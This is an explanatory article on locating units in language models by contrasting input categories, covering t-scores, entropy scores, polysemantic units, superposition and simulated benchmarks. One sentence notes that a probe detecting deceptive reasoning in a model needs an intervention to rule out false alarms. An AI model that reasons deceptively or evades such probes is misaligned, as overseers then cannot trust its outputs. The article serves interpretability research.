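# Locating the parts of a neural network that serve several concepts

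## How units are located by comparing categories

Functional localisation is the search for the parts of a brain or an artificial neural network that serve a particular ability. Researchers usually present two kinds of input, one that calls on the ability and one that does not, and pick out the parts whose activity differs most between the two. Neuroscientists developed the procedure for brain scans, and researchers have since applied it to large language models, the networks behind AI chatbots, to look for parts that handle grammar, arithmetic, a particular language or reasoning about other people's beliefs. The method takes little computation because it needs no further training of the network. However, it can miss parts that serve several abilities, because their activity may differ little between inputs that call on different ones.

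### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. A series of blocks updates this list, and each block contains two modules. The attention module consists of several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. It expands the list into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in it, and shrinks the result back to the original length. Both modules add their output to the stream, so the stream after any block equals the starting numbers plus everything the modules have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

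A unit is one number in this internal activity. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) treats each coordinate of each block's output as a unit. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 blocks that each output 4,096 numbers, so it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. Other papers count the numbers inside the MLP layers, which are usually called neurons. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports about 352,000 neurons in the smallest LLaMA-2 model and 2.29 million in the largest.

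The choice between MLP neurons and residual stream coordinates affects what a located unit can mean. Inside an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron is a natural unit to examine. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates in this way, and a concept may lie along any direction in the stream. A single coordinate can still be measured, but it may capture only part of the concept.

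### From brain scans to language models

The language version of the method comes from *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues, 2010). Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain. Its smallest unit, the voxel, is a small volume of tissue that contains many neurons, whereas a unit in a network is a single number that a researcher can read exactly. The analogy between voxels and network units is looser still in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), which adapts the fMRI procedure to image generators and treats a whole linear module as one "Unit Neuron".

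Vision researchers had already used short scans of individual people to find the brain regions for faces and for places. Language studies mostly averaged over groups, and they disagreed about what each region did. Fedorenko and colleagues suspected that averaging partly caused the disagreement, because the same function is in a slightly different place in each person's brain. In their own data from 25 people, no voxel responded significantly in more than 18. They therefore located the language regions separately in each person.

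For this they needed a contrast, a comparison of activity on one category of input with activity on another. They compared sentences, such as "the dog chased the cat all day long", with strings of pronounceable non-words, such as one beginning "boker desh he the driles". A cruder contrast, such as reading a text against looking at a cross on a screen, produces strong activity but probably also picks up regions that are not specific to language. The non-word strings resemble sentences in their low-level properties but lack most of the word meanings and the sentence structure, so the difference in activity roughly reflects the processing of meaning at the level of words and sentences.

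Even well-matched categories can differ in an unwanted way. Sentences are more interesting than non-words, for example, and a region might respond to that difference. In a second experiment, participants therefore had to say whether a given word or non-word had appeared in the string they had just read. Non-words are harder to remember, so any effect of attention should have produced a stronger response to them than to sentences. The researchers also selected the regions using all but one run of each scan and measured the response on the remaining run, because selecting and measuring on the same data exaggerates the difference. Thirteen regions passed these checks and further checks with new participants and spoken material, although three of them had a marginal result on one criterion.

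Brain researchers still use the contrast, often with a simple selection rule. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* and *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization* both keep the 10% of voxels that respond most strongly within each of several broad areas.

### The procedure in five steps

A fixed set of contrasting inputs, together with a rule for choosing the units that differ most between them, is a localiser. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the neuroscientists' language localiser and applied it to 18 language models, almost unchanged:

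1. Choose two sets of inputs. Theirs were 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. They cut every input to at most twelve tokens, so that the two sets would have similar lengths.
2. Run each input through the model and record the activity of every unit, here at the output of every block.
3. Reduce the record to one number per unit and input. A unit has a separate value at each token, and for the language localiser the researchers kept the value at the last one, where the model has the whole string behind it. The alternative is to average over all the tokens.
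4. Score each unit. The score was the statistic of a Welch's t-test, which sets the difference between a unit's two averages against the scatter within each set. A unit that is reliably more active on sentences gets a high positive score.
5. Rank the units and keep the top share. One per cent of the units in LLaMA-3-8B comes to about 1,310, and these make up the model's "language network".

The score in step 4 measures selectivity, meaning how much more a unit responds to one category than to the others tested. A language unit in this sense is a unit that responds more to these sentences than to these strings. Finding out how it responds to music, computer code or arithmetic requires testing it on those inputs too.

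Each step can be done in different ways. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged over tokens for their other localisers. One compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. Another, for reasoning about minds, compared ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph or map is out of date. Both sets involve a false representation of the world, but only the first involves somebody's mind. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) also averages over tokens.

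*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares unit activity on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It discards the sign of the activity before scoring, so a unit with a large negative value counts as strongly active. It keeps the top 1% of units, then repeats the search at 0.5% and 5% to check whether the findings hold. A fixed percentage selects the same number of units however weak the differences are. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) instead keeps every unit whose difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, so the number of units can vary. Some of its localisers also require a unit to pass more than one contrast.

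### The main variants

The two-category contrast is the simplest design. With more categories, a researcher can compare each category in turn with all the others pooled together.

Another variant compares all the categories at once by computing each neuron's entropy, a measure of how evenly its activity is spread across them. Tang and colleagues fed models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of several languages and recorded how often each neuron's activity rose above zero. A neuron active almost only on French, for example, has low entropy. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, after excluding those that were rarely active on any language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same score.

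The remaining design uses paired inputs that differ in one detail. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, built pairs such as "the key is" and "the keys are", or 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, where the small change alters the correct continuation. They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two inputs by the sensitivity of the output to that neuron. Unlike a t-test, this score estimates how far the output would move if the neuron's activity on one input were replaced with its activity on the other. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The two sums share nearly all their content, so this design isolates something much narrower than what distinguishes arithmetic from everything else.

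### Polysemantic units, distributed codes and hubs

A network can depart from a one-to-one match between units and concepts in at least three ways. These have different causes and need different tests, though writers sometimes confuse them.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron might become active on both bread recipes and chess notation, and switching it off might make the network worse at both. Under the definition in Barez and colleagues, the neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and interfering with it must affect the behaviour tied to each.

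In a distributed code, a pattern across many units represents a concept, and no single unit has to reveal it. Suppose each of 1,000 units is 0.1 higher on sarcastic text than on sincere text, but also fluctuates by about 1 for other reasons. Any one unit is nearly useless for detecting sarcasm, because the shift is a tenth of the noise. When all 1,000 units are added together, the shift grows to 100, while the fluctuations, if they are independent, grow only to about 32, so sarcasm stands out clearly. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) report real cases of this general kind in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They disrupted syntax and semantics separately in language models by removing different groups of directions in the activity, although the two functions used overlapping populations of neurons.

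A hub is a component or shared representation that many categories of content depend on. An attention head that links each "he" or "she" to the right person would be a hub, because it does the same job in novels, court judgments and football reports. The baking-and-chess neuron is different because it happens to do two unrelated jobs. A likely example in the brain is the Multiple Demand network, whose regions respond more to hard tasks than to easy ones, whether the task is spatial, verbal or mathematical. Neuroscientists find it by varying the difficulty of a task rather than its subject. Tang and colleagues supposed that language models have both language-specific regions and language-agnostic ones, which hold general knowledge used in every language.

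The three can also occur together. A hub may be a pattern over many units, and a unit in that pattern may have other uses. The superposition hypothesis, which is widely discussed, attributes both polysemantic units and distributed codes to a single cause. On this view, a network stores more features (directions in its activity that each stand for one concept or property) than it has units, so the directions have to overlap. Each feature then spreads over many units, and each unit takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues treat this as only a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough units for all its features.

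### What "where is it?" can mean

Suppose a network completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Asking where the network stores this fact can mean at least three things, and each needs a different experiment.

Researchers often test where information can be read by using a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the information from recorded activity. A localiser's t-score also tests this, but crudely, because it treats each unit separately. An fMRI contrast likewise shows only where activity differs.

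The usual way to test what a behaviour depends on is ablation, which switches a component off, by setting its activity to zero or to its average, to see what the network can no longer do. AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the units their localiser had selected and compared the damage with that from ablating an equal number of randomly chosen units. The corresponding evidence for the brain comes from patients with damage confined to the language areas, who lose much of their language but largely keep their arithmetic and general reasoning. The score used by Han and colleagues already estimates dependence, which is why calculating it requires the output as well as the activity.

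Researchers can also look for where a change would alter the model's behaviour in a chosen way. Tang and colleagues did this when they switched some neurons on and others off to steer which language a model answered in. Editing a fact by changing the network's weights is another example.

Probing components, switching them off and overwriting their outputs can identify different places. If a middle block supplies "Paris" and the residual stream carries it onward, a probe may find it in every later block, most of which did nothing to produce it. If two components each supply it, switching off either one alone may change nothing, even though the answer depends on the pair. Overwriting the last block's output can make the network answer "Rome" without changing the part that retrieved the capital. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a probe that detects deceptive reasoning still needs an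 intervention to rule out a false alarm, and that even a mechanism confirmed by intervention does not guarantee reliable control.

Choosing one meaning does not determine the result either. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for English-selective and Chinese-selective neurons in 17 models, scored by attribution and checked by ablation. The search found some language-specific structure in most of the models, but which language it belonged to, and how cleanly it separated from the other, varied with the measure of importance used to choose the neurons.

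## What a contrast can and cannot register

A localiser scores each unit with a short formula, and that formula alone determines much of what the method can find. Some units that a network depends on will always score close to zero. A rule that keeps a fixed percentage of units will select some even when none has a special role. Both limits follow from arithmetic, so they hold for any network.

### What the t-score measures

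AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by Welch's t, which compares one unit's activity on two sets of inputs:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄₁ is the unit's average activity on the first set of inputs, s₁ is the standard deviation of that activity, and n₁ is the number of inputs in the set. The top of the fraction is the difference between the two averages. The bottom estimates how much this difference would vary by chance if a researcher drew new inputs of the same two kinds. When both sets contain n inputs and have the same standard deviation σ, a difference of δ gives t = (δ/σ) × √(n/2). The language localiser uses 240 inputs per set, so √(n/2) is about 11, and a difference of three standard deviations gives a t of about 33.

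This formula does not include the network's output. Suppose a unit stays close to 5.0 on every input, and later blocks use it as a fixed reference for scaling other signals. Setting the unit to zero might ruin all of the network's output, yet its expected score is zero because its average is the same on sentences and non-words. A hub that is equally active on both sets also has an expected score of zero. Activation patching, which swaps a component's activity between two paired inputs, likewise misses a component that is equally active on both.

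The formula also compares only averages. Suppose a unit's activation is +1 for sentences with a singular subject, −1 for sentences with a plural subject, and 0 for strings of non-words. It distinguishes singular from plural and doesn't respond to non-words, so it should count as a language unit. But if half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, its average on sentences is 0, the same as its average on non-words, so its score is 0.

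Ranking units by t favours consistent differences over large ones. A unit with a mean difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a t of about 22, while a unit with a mean difference of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 has a t of about 11. The second unit ranks lower even though it changes 30 times as much between the two sets.

The result of a contrast also depends on which tokens are measured. If a unit is active at only one token in a twelve-token sentence, averaging over the tokens reduces its response to a twelfth, and measuring only the last token misses it unless the unit is active there.

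### One category against all the others

Suppose a researcher compares each of K categories, all with equally many inputs, with the rest pooled together, and a unit responds with strength a to k of them and not at all to the others. For one of the categories it serves, its average is a. Of the remaining K − 1 categories, it responds to k − 1, so its average over them is a(k − 1)/(K − 1). The difference is

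a − a(k − 1)/(K − 1) = a(K − k)/(K − 1)

With ten categories, the difference shrinks as the unit serves more of them. The last column gives the approximate t when a is three times the standard deviation of the noise and each category has 240 inputs.

| Categories the unit serves (k) | Difference | Approximate t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 44 |
| 2 | 0.89a | 38 |
| 5 | 0.56a | 22 |
| 9 | 0.11a | 4.7 |
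| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A unit that serves two categories keeps almost all of its score, so the comparison still works well when sharing is modest. A unit that serves nine out of ten has a t of 4.7, which would pass most significance tests. However, it ranks far below any equally strong unit that serves only one category, so a rule that keeps the top 1% will probably drop it. A unit that serves all ten scores zero, so neither rule selects it.

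The unit that serves nine categories averages 0 on the tenth and a on the other nine, so its score for the tenth is −a. This is as large as the score of a fully dedicated unit, but with the opposite sign. A ranking that ignores the sign would place it among the units most specific to the only category it does not serve.

### Entropy scores

Tang and colleagues call their entropy score language activation probability entropy. It starts from pᵢ, the share of tokens in language i on which a neuron's activity is above zero. Dividing each pᵢ by the sum over all languages gives shares qᵢ that add up to 1, and the score is

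entropy = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

If a neuron is equally active in k languages and never active in the others, each of the k shares is 1/k and the sum is log k. A neuron active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in two scores 0.69. The study covers seven languages, so a neuron equally active in all of them gets the highest possible score, log 7, or about 1.95. Because the method keeps only the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores, it discards those that serve every language.

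That suits the method's purpose, which is to find language-specific neurons, though "specific" is used loosely here. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons, but the counts for the individual languages add up to about 34,500, so each selected neuron is assigned to about 1.5 languages on average.

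The score also depends on the whole set of languages, so weak activity in many of them can raise a neuron's entropy more than full activity in a second one. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 6% of tokens in each of the other six languages has an entropy of about 1.33, even though it is ten times as active in French as in any other language. A neuron that is equally active in French and Spanish and inactive in the others has an entropy of only 0.69.

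The minimum activity level that Tang and colleagues set also has a drawback. In the largest model, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of the tokens of at least one language. This threshold excludes neurons that are active at a low rate almost everywhere, but it also excludes a neuron that handles only the French subjunctive, for example.

Selecting neurons by low entropy can miss some that a language depends on, and English may be an example. Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English and about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. They suggest that English needs fewer because it dominates the model's training data. Another possible explanation is that the neurons English depends on are active for all the languages, so their high entropy excludes them. This fits their own account of the model, in which the early layers convert every language into a common form close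 to that of English.

Recording only whether a neuron's activity is above zero also loses information. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes two cases that an entropy score misses. A neuron may be above zero on every token but much higher in one language than in the rest, so the shares are equal across languages and the entropy is at its maximum. A neuron may also fall to a distinctive negative value in one language, which the score treats as inactivity.

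The paper's alternative compares the full distributions of a neuron's values in each pair of languages by the area they share, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. It selects neurons whose values split the languages into two well-separated groups. On Llama-3.1-8B, overwriting the English neurons found by the entropy score did no measurable damage to English, while overwriting those found by the new method raised the model's prediction error (negative log-likelihood) on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. The low count of English neurons was therefore at least partly due to the entropy score, although Tang and colleagues studied an older model.

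In the same experiment, 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with at least one other language, most often Japanese, which shares characters with Chinese. Overwriting the neurons specific to Chinese raised the error on Chinese by only 0.01, whereas overwriting the Chinese–Japanese group raised it by 1.24. A search for one language at a time would have suggested that the model has almost no machinery for Chinese. The new method is still limited because it also looks for differences. It never selects a neuron whose values have the same distribution in all seven languages, since the overlap is then 1 for every pair.

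### Signals spread over many units

The units of a distributed code do differ in activity between the categories, but each by very little. Suppose that a concept shifts the activity of a network by a total of δ, spread evenly over m units. Each unit then shifts by δ/√m, since the squares of the shifts have to add up to δ². Putting this into the formula gives each unit a score of

t = δ√n / (σ√(2m))

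With δ = 3σ and n = 240, a unit that holds a concept alone has a t-statistic of about 33. If 1,000 units share the concept, each has a t-statistic of about 1.04.

A cut-off of about t = 2.33 lets through 1% of pure-noise units by chance and about 10% of the units that carry the concept. In a model with 131,072 units, of which 1,000 carry the concept, a localiser that keeps the top 1% would return 1,310 units. About 95 of these would carry the concept and about 1,215 would not. The localiser would miss the other 905 or so relevant units.

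Small sets of inputs make spread-out concepts even harder to detect. The localiser for reasoning about minds that AlKhamissi and colleagues used has ten stories in each set. There, a concept in one unit still reaches a t of about 6.7, but a concept spread over 1,000 units reaches only 0.2 in each, so barely more of those units pass than would by chance. More inputs help, because t grows with the square root of the number of inputs, but raising t from 1.04 to 5 would take about 5,500 inputs per set.

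A better remedy is to add the units together before testing them, as in the sarcasm example, but this time weighting each one by its share of the signal. This projects the activations onto a direction in activation space. The weighted shifts again add up to δ, and the combined noise, if independent across units, still has a standard deviation of σ, so t is about 33, as if one unit carried the whole concept. The gain is smaller if the units share noise. When the shared noise runs along the same direction as the signal, a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of units reduces t to about 10.

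Finding the right weights is difficult. An obvious choice is to weight each unit by the difference between its average activity on the two sets, but this difference includes noise, which adds up across 1,000 units. If a researcher computes the weights from 240 inputs per set and tests them on the same inputs, 1,000 units of pure noise produce a t of about 32, almost exactly what the real concept should produce, because the weights fit the chance differences in that sample.

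Testing on new inputs removes the illusion, because pure noise then scores about zero. The real concept scores about 24 on new inputs, below 33 because the estimated direction is slightly off. A single-unit contrast carries the same risk on a smaller scale, which is why Fedorenko and colleagues held out a run of their brain scans.

### Units that respond to a combination

A unit can also respond to a relation between two properties without responding to either one alone. For example, a unit that detects mistakes in number agreement is active on "the key are" and "the keys is" but inactive on "the key is" and "the keys are".

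| | "is" | "are" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the key" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "the keys" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The unit averages 0.5 for both singular and plural subjects, and for both "is" and "are". In statistical terms, it has an interaction but no main effect. Adding more inputs does not help either comparison detect the unit, because the true difference is zero in both.

The unit shows up only when a researcher compares matching with mismatching phrases, and the researcher has to think of that comparison in advance. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* makes this kind of comparison between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But the number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,023 main effects and interactions, and a unit could respond to any one of these alone.

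### Keeping only positive differences

AlKhamissi and colleagues kept only units with a positive t value, which are more active on sentences than on non-words. This rule excludes units that are less active on sentences by the same amount, even though they carry just as much information about the difference.

The sign of a residual stream coordinate is arbitrary. In a LLaMA model, reversing the signs of all the weights that write to or read from a coordinate would multiply it by −1 everywhere without changing the model's outputs. But a unit that scored +33 would then score −33 and drop out of the "language network". The rule therefore selects some coordinates and rejects equally relevant ones only because of the signs they happened to get in training.

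MLP neurons are different because their nonlinear function lets large positive values through and squeezes negative ones towards zero, so a high value is a more natural sign that the neuron is in use. But the rule can still discard MLP neurons that matter, as the English neurons with distinctive negative values show.

### Keeping a fixed percentage

If none of the 131,072 units responds differently to the two categories, every score is noise, but a top-1% rule still selects 1,310 units. Their t-scores would range from about 2.3 to more than 4, and they might appear to form a pattern on a chart of the network's layers.

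One way to check whether the selected units reflect real differences or noise is to repeat the search with new inputs. If they reflect only noise, the two sets of 1,310 units would share about 13 by chance, whereas real differences would recur. Another way is to require statistical significance. Limiting the chance of even one false alarm among 131,072 tests to 5% requires a t of about 5.

A statistically significant difference does not show that a unit is specialised. With 5,000 inputs per set, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a t of 5. Two large sets of text usually differ in many small ways, such as how often particular words appear, so a great many units may pass the test. Selecting a fixed percentage of units can also miss specialised ones. If 5% of the units were specialised, a 1% rule would leave out four-fifths of them.

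### Categories nobody tested

A unit that responds to one tested category and several untested ones looks the same as a unit dedicated to the tested one. Mistaking the first for the second is called false specificity, and it is easy to do. Suppose that some units each respond to three of ten categories, and a researcher tests three of the ten at random. Of the units that respond to at least one tested category, about 74% respond to exactly one and so appear specialised.

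Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied individual coordinates, or units, in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google. For each unit, they found the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most strongly and looked for a common theme. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have had a clear but misleading account of the unit.

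Annotators examined the sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen units and found a common pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. Across four datasets, units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions in activation space produced the illusion as often as single units did. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and partly to the way similar sentences lie close together within each region. The most active sentences in any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, even if the direction represents no particular concept. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

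Their method looked at the most strongly activating examples rather than a contrast, but the same concern applies to a localiser. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly addressed this by testing their language units on arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters, and found a stronger response to sentences than to any of these. However, they reported averages over the selected units, so some individual units could still respond strongly to code.

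### Superposition in toy models

The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect sharing between unrelated concepts almost everywhere, which would make it more than a minor concern. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) provides the main demonstration, using very small networks trained on artificial data whose features were all known in advance.

Each input is a list of features, x. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a smaller number of units, h = Wx, and then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction, more heavily for features that the researchers designated as more important.

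With five features and two units, the number of features the network stores depends on their sparsity. If all the features are present all the time, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and does not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

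Storing another feature reduces the error on that feature, but its direction has to overlap with the others, so one active feature produces false readings for its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues call these effects feature benefit and interference. In a linear network, interference always outweighs the benefit once the dimensions are full. ReLU reduces the interference by removing negative false readings, and a small negative bias b can also remove weak positive ones. This works best when only one feature is active at a time. With five features at 90% sparsity, only about 8% of inputs have two or more active features.

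The pentagon also shows what a contrast would measure in such a network. The table gives the activity of the two units when each feature is present alone at full strength, with the pentagon turned so that the first feature lies along unit 1. The five directions add up to zero, so the difference between a unit's activity for one feature and its average activity for the other four is 1.25 times the number shown.

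| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A localiser that keeps positive differences would assign A to unit 1, B mainly to unit 2, C to unit 2, and E only weakly to unit 1. It would find nothing for D, although the network stores D exactly as well as A. Turning the pentagon would change all these assignments without changing how well the network stores any feature. Looking along five directions instead of two units would recover all five features. Researchers train networks called sparse autoencoders to find such directions.

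Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) later made the theory more exact in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by working through the smallest case, in which two features share one unit by pushing it in opposite directions. If each feature is present 1% of the time, a readout with ReLU captures about 99% of the variation in each. The best linear readout captures only 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore give a mediocre result for a feature that the network could recover almost perfectly.

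The number of features active at once also limits how reliably they can be identified. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, studied when a ReLU readout can identify exactly which features are active. For well-spread directions in d dimensions, it works for every combination of up to about √d active features. For random combinations, it almost always works up to about d/log n, where n is the total number of features. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, these come to 64 and roughly 300, ignoring constant factors that the theory does not specify.

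Beyond such limits, different combinations of features can become hard or impossible to tell apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of red, green and blue stored in two dimensions at equal angles. A dark red and a salmon pink then produce identical activity, so no contrast on that layer could distinguish them.

Averaging over many inputs protects a localiser from some of this interference. If an overlapping feature is equally common in both sets, its effect cancels out in the difference between the averages. But if the sentences in one set are also more formal, the direction for formality adds to that difference, and the contrast cannot separate it from the concept of interest.

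### Polysemantic units without superposition

Researchers noticed polysemantic units well before they had a theory of them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2016 study of "multifaceted" neurons, and describes a well-known neuron in an image network that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Neuroscientists call the same phenomenon mixed selectivity, but not every such unit is evidence of superposition.

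The simplest way to make a unit respond to several features is a rotation. If two features each have a unit to themselves and both directions are turned by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features, with about 71% of the original strength. The two directions are still perpendicular, and turning them back restores the original arrangement exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether a readout can recover the features, and ignore how many concepts each unit responds to. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemantic neurons to this freedom in choosing coordinates, and gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to lipstick and to wild boars. According to the paper, nonlinear functions make features more likely to line up with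 individual neurons but do not remove the mixing entirely.

Rotation matters most in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could apply any invertible transformation to such a space, and its inverse to the weights that follow, without changing the model's behavior.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed with theory and experiments that such neurons arise even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. A network's weights are random before training, so a neuron may happen to respond slightly to two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both responses. These overlaps are common, as shared birthdays are, because there are so many possible pairs. If 1,000 features each settled on one of 4,000 neurons at random, about 125 pairs of features would share a neuron,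 even though at least three-quarters of the neurons would have no feature.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of input. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the top neurons were the same for positive and negative film reviews, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But both classes are English film reviews, so a neuron that handles English grammar or cinema would be highly active on both without having two unrelated functions. The measure therefore does not separate polysemantic neurons from hubs and generally active neurons.

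Rotation can also create a misleading overlap. If two concepts each have a t of 33 in a separate unit, a 45-degree rotation gives each concept a t of about 23 in both units, still far above any usual cut-off. A localiser for either concept would then return the same two units, although the concepts remain completely separate in the network.

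## Tests where the right answer is known by other means

The calculations so far show what a contrast would miss if a network contained certain kinds of unit. To measure how much it misses in practice, a researcher needs another way to know which parts matter. Researchers can know this for a simulated network built for the purpose, and for a computer chip with a design that engineers understand completely. For the human brain, the closest substitute is knowing which abilities people lose after damage to a particular region.

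### A simulated brain with labelled units

Cox and Rogers (2021), in *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, trained a small autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) on 72 patterns from two categories, A and B, which could stand for faces and places. They trained it ten times from different random starting weights and treated the ten trained networks as ten people in a brain-imaging study. Each unit represented a voxel, and its activity plus random noise represented the scanner's reading.

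Two groups of units encoded the category. Some input and output units encoded it independently, with each one slightly but reliably more active for A or for B. A group of hidden units, which sit between input and output, encoded it jointly. Patterns from the same category always produced similar activity across this group, but a single hidden unit might be more active for A, more active for B or equally active for both, and this varied between trained networks. The other units either responded to the patterns without encoding the category or held only noise. A good method would return only the two informative groups.

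Many imaging methods also use a voxel's position, so Cox and Rogers laid out the units on an imaginary cortex in two ways. In the localised layout, the informative hidden units occupied a separate area, in the same place in every network. In the dispersed layout, four separate areas each held a mixture of informative, uninformative and noise units, and the order of units within each area differed between networks. The connections were the same in both layouts.

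| Method | Independent input/output units | Joint code, localised | Joint code, dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate contrast | Found, with their direction | Missed | Missed |
| Searchlight, best size | About half | Almost all | Missed |
| Decoding with an L2 penalty | No usable selection | No usable selection | No usable selection |
| Decoding with an L1 penalty | One unit | Two units | Two units |
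| Sparse-overlapping-sets LASSO | Many | Almost all | Almost all |

The univariate contrast is the imaging version of a localiser's t-test. Cox and Rogers smoothed each unit's activity over a window of three neighbouring units, then compared A with B at each position across the ten networks. Both kinds of averaging obscure the hidden units' preferences, because neighbours with opposite preferences cancel out, as do units that prefer A in one network and B in another.

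A localiser for a language model has neither problem, because it tests each unit separately within one network. It would therefore find some of the hidden units that this contrast missed. But with 36 patterns per category, a unit's mean activation has to differ between categories by at least three-quarters of the noise's standard deviation to pass the significance threshold that Cox and Rogers used. The localiser would still miss a code spread so thinly over many units that each one differs by less than that.

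A searchlight analysis measures how accurately a classifier can distinguish A from B using the activity in a small window of neighbouring units. The researcher records the accuracy at the window's centre, then moves the window along. The method worked well when the informative hidden units were neighbours, but it failed in the dispersed layout, where no window held enough of them in the same place across networks. Widening the window did not help, and the largest one obscured the joint code even in the localised layout. Because a searchlight yields only an accuracy, it also cannot show which category a given unit responds to more strongly.

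Whole-brain decoding ignores position and trains one classifier on all the units, with a weight for each. A real scan has thousands of voxels but few examples, so training adds a penalty on the weights because the classifier could otherwise easily fit noise. An L2 penalty, based on the squares of the weights, keeps them small but rarely makes any of them zero. An L1 penalty, also called LASSO, is based on their absolute values and pushes most of them to exactly zero.

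The two decoders were about equally accurate on new patterns, at 59.2% and 57.2% where guessing would give 50%, but they weighted the units very differently. The L2 decoder gave every unit some weight, and its largest weights fell on informative units no more often than chance. The L1 decoder reliably selected only three units, all of them informative. A researcher could trust those three but could not conclude anything about the units left out, because when several units carry much the same information, an L1 decoder needs only a few of them.

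### How the sparse-overlapping-sets LASSO works

Cox and Rogers' own method is also a decoder, with a penalty that favours groups of nearby units. It places the units of all ten networks in a common space and divides that space into overlapping sets, each containing every unit within a certain distance of a central point. One set therefore includes units from different networks. The method then fits all the networks at once. The penalty for each set is

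(1 − γ) Σ|β| + γ √(Σβ²)

where β is the weight of a unit in the set and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The first part is the ordinary L1 penalty, which keeps the number of chosen units small. The second part makes it cheaper to choose units from the same set. Two units with a weight of 1 each add √2, or about 1.41, if they share a set, but 1 + 1 = 2 if they belong to separate sets.

The decoder therefore tends to select units that lie near each other, within and across networks. Their weights can differ, even in sign, so it can select neighbours that prefer opposite categories. Cox and Rogers chose the value of γ that gave the best predictions on held-out data. At γ = 0 the method becomes ordinary LASSO, so this procedure can turn the grouping off if the informative units are not clustered.

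On the simulated networks, the method reached 68.3% accuracy, well above the other decoders, and found almost all the informative hidden units in both layouts. However, the simulation suited the method, because even in the dispersed layout the informative units clustered in the same four areas in every network, and the penalty favors such clustering. The penalty would help less if the code had no regional pattern.

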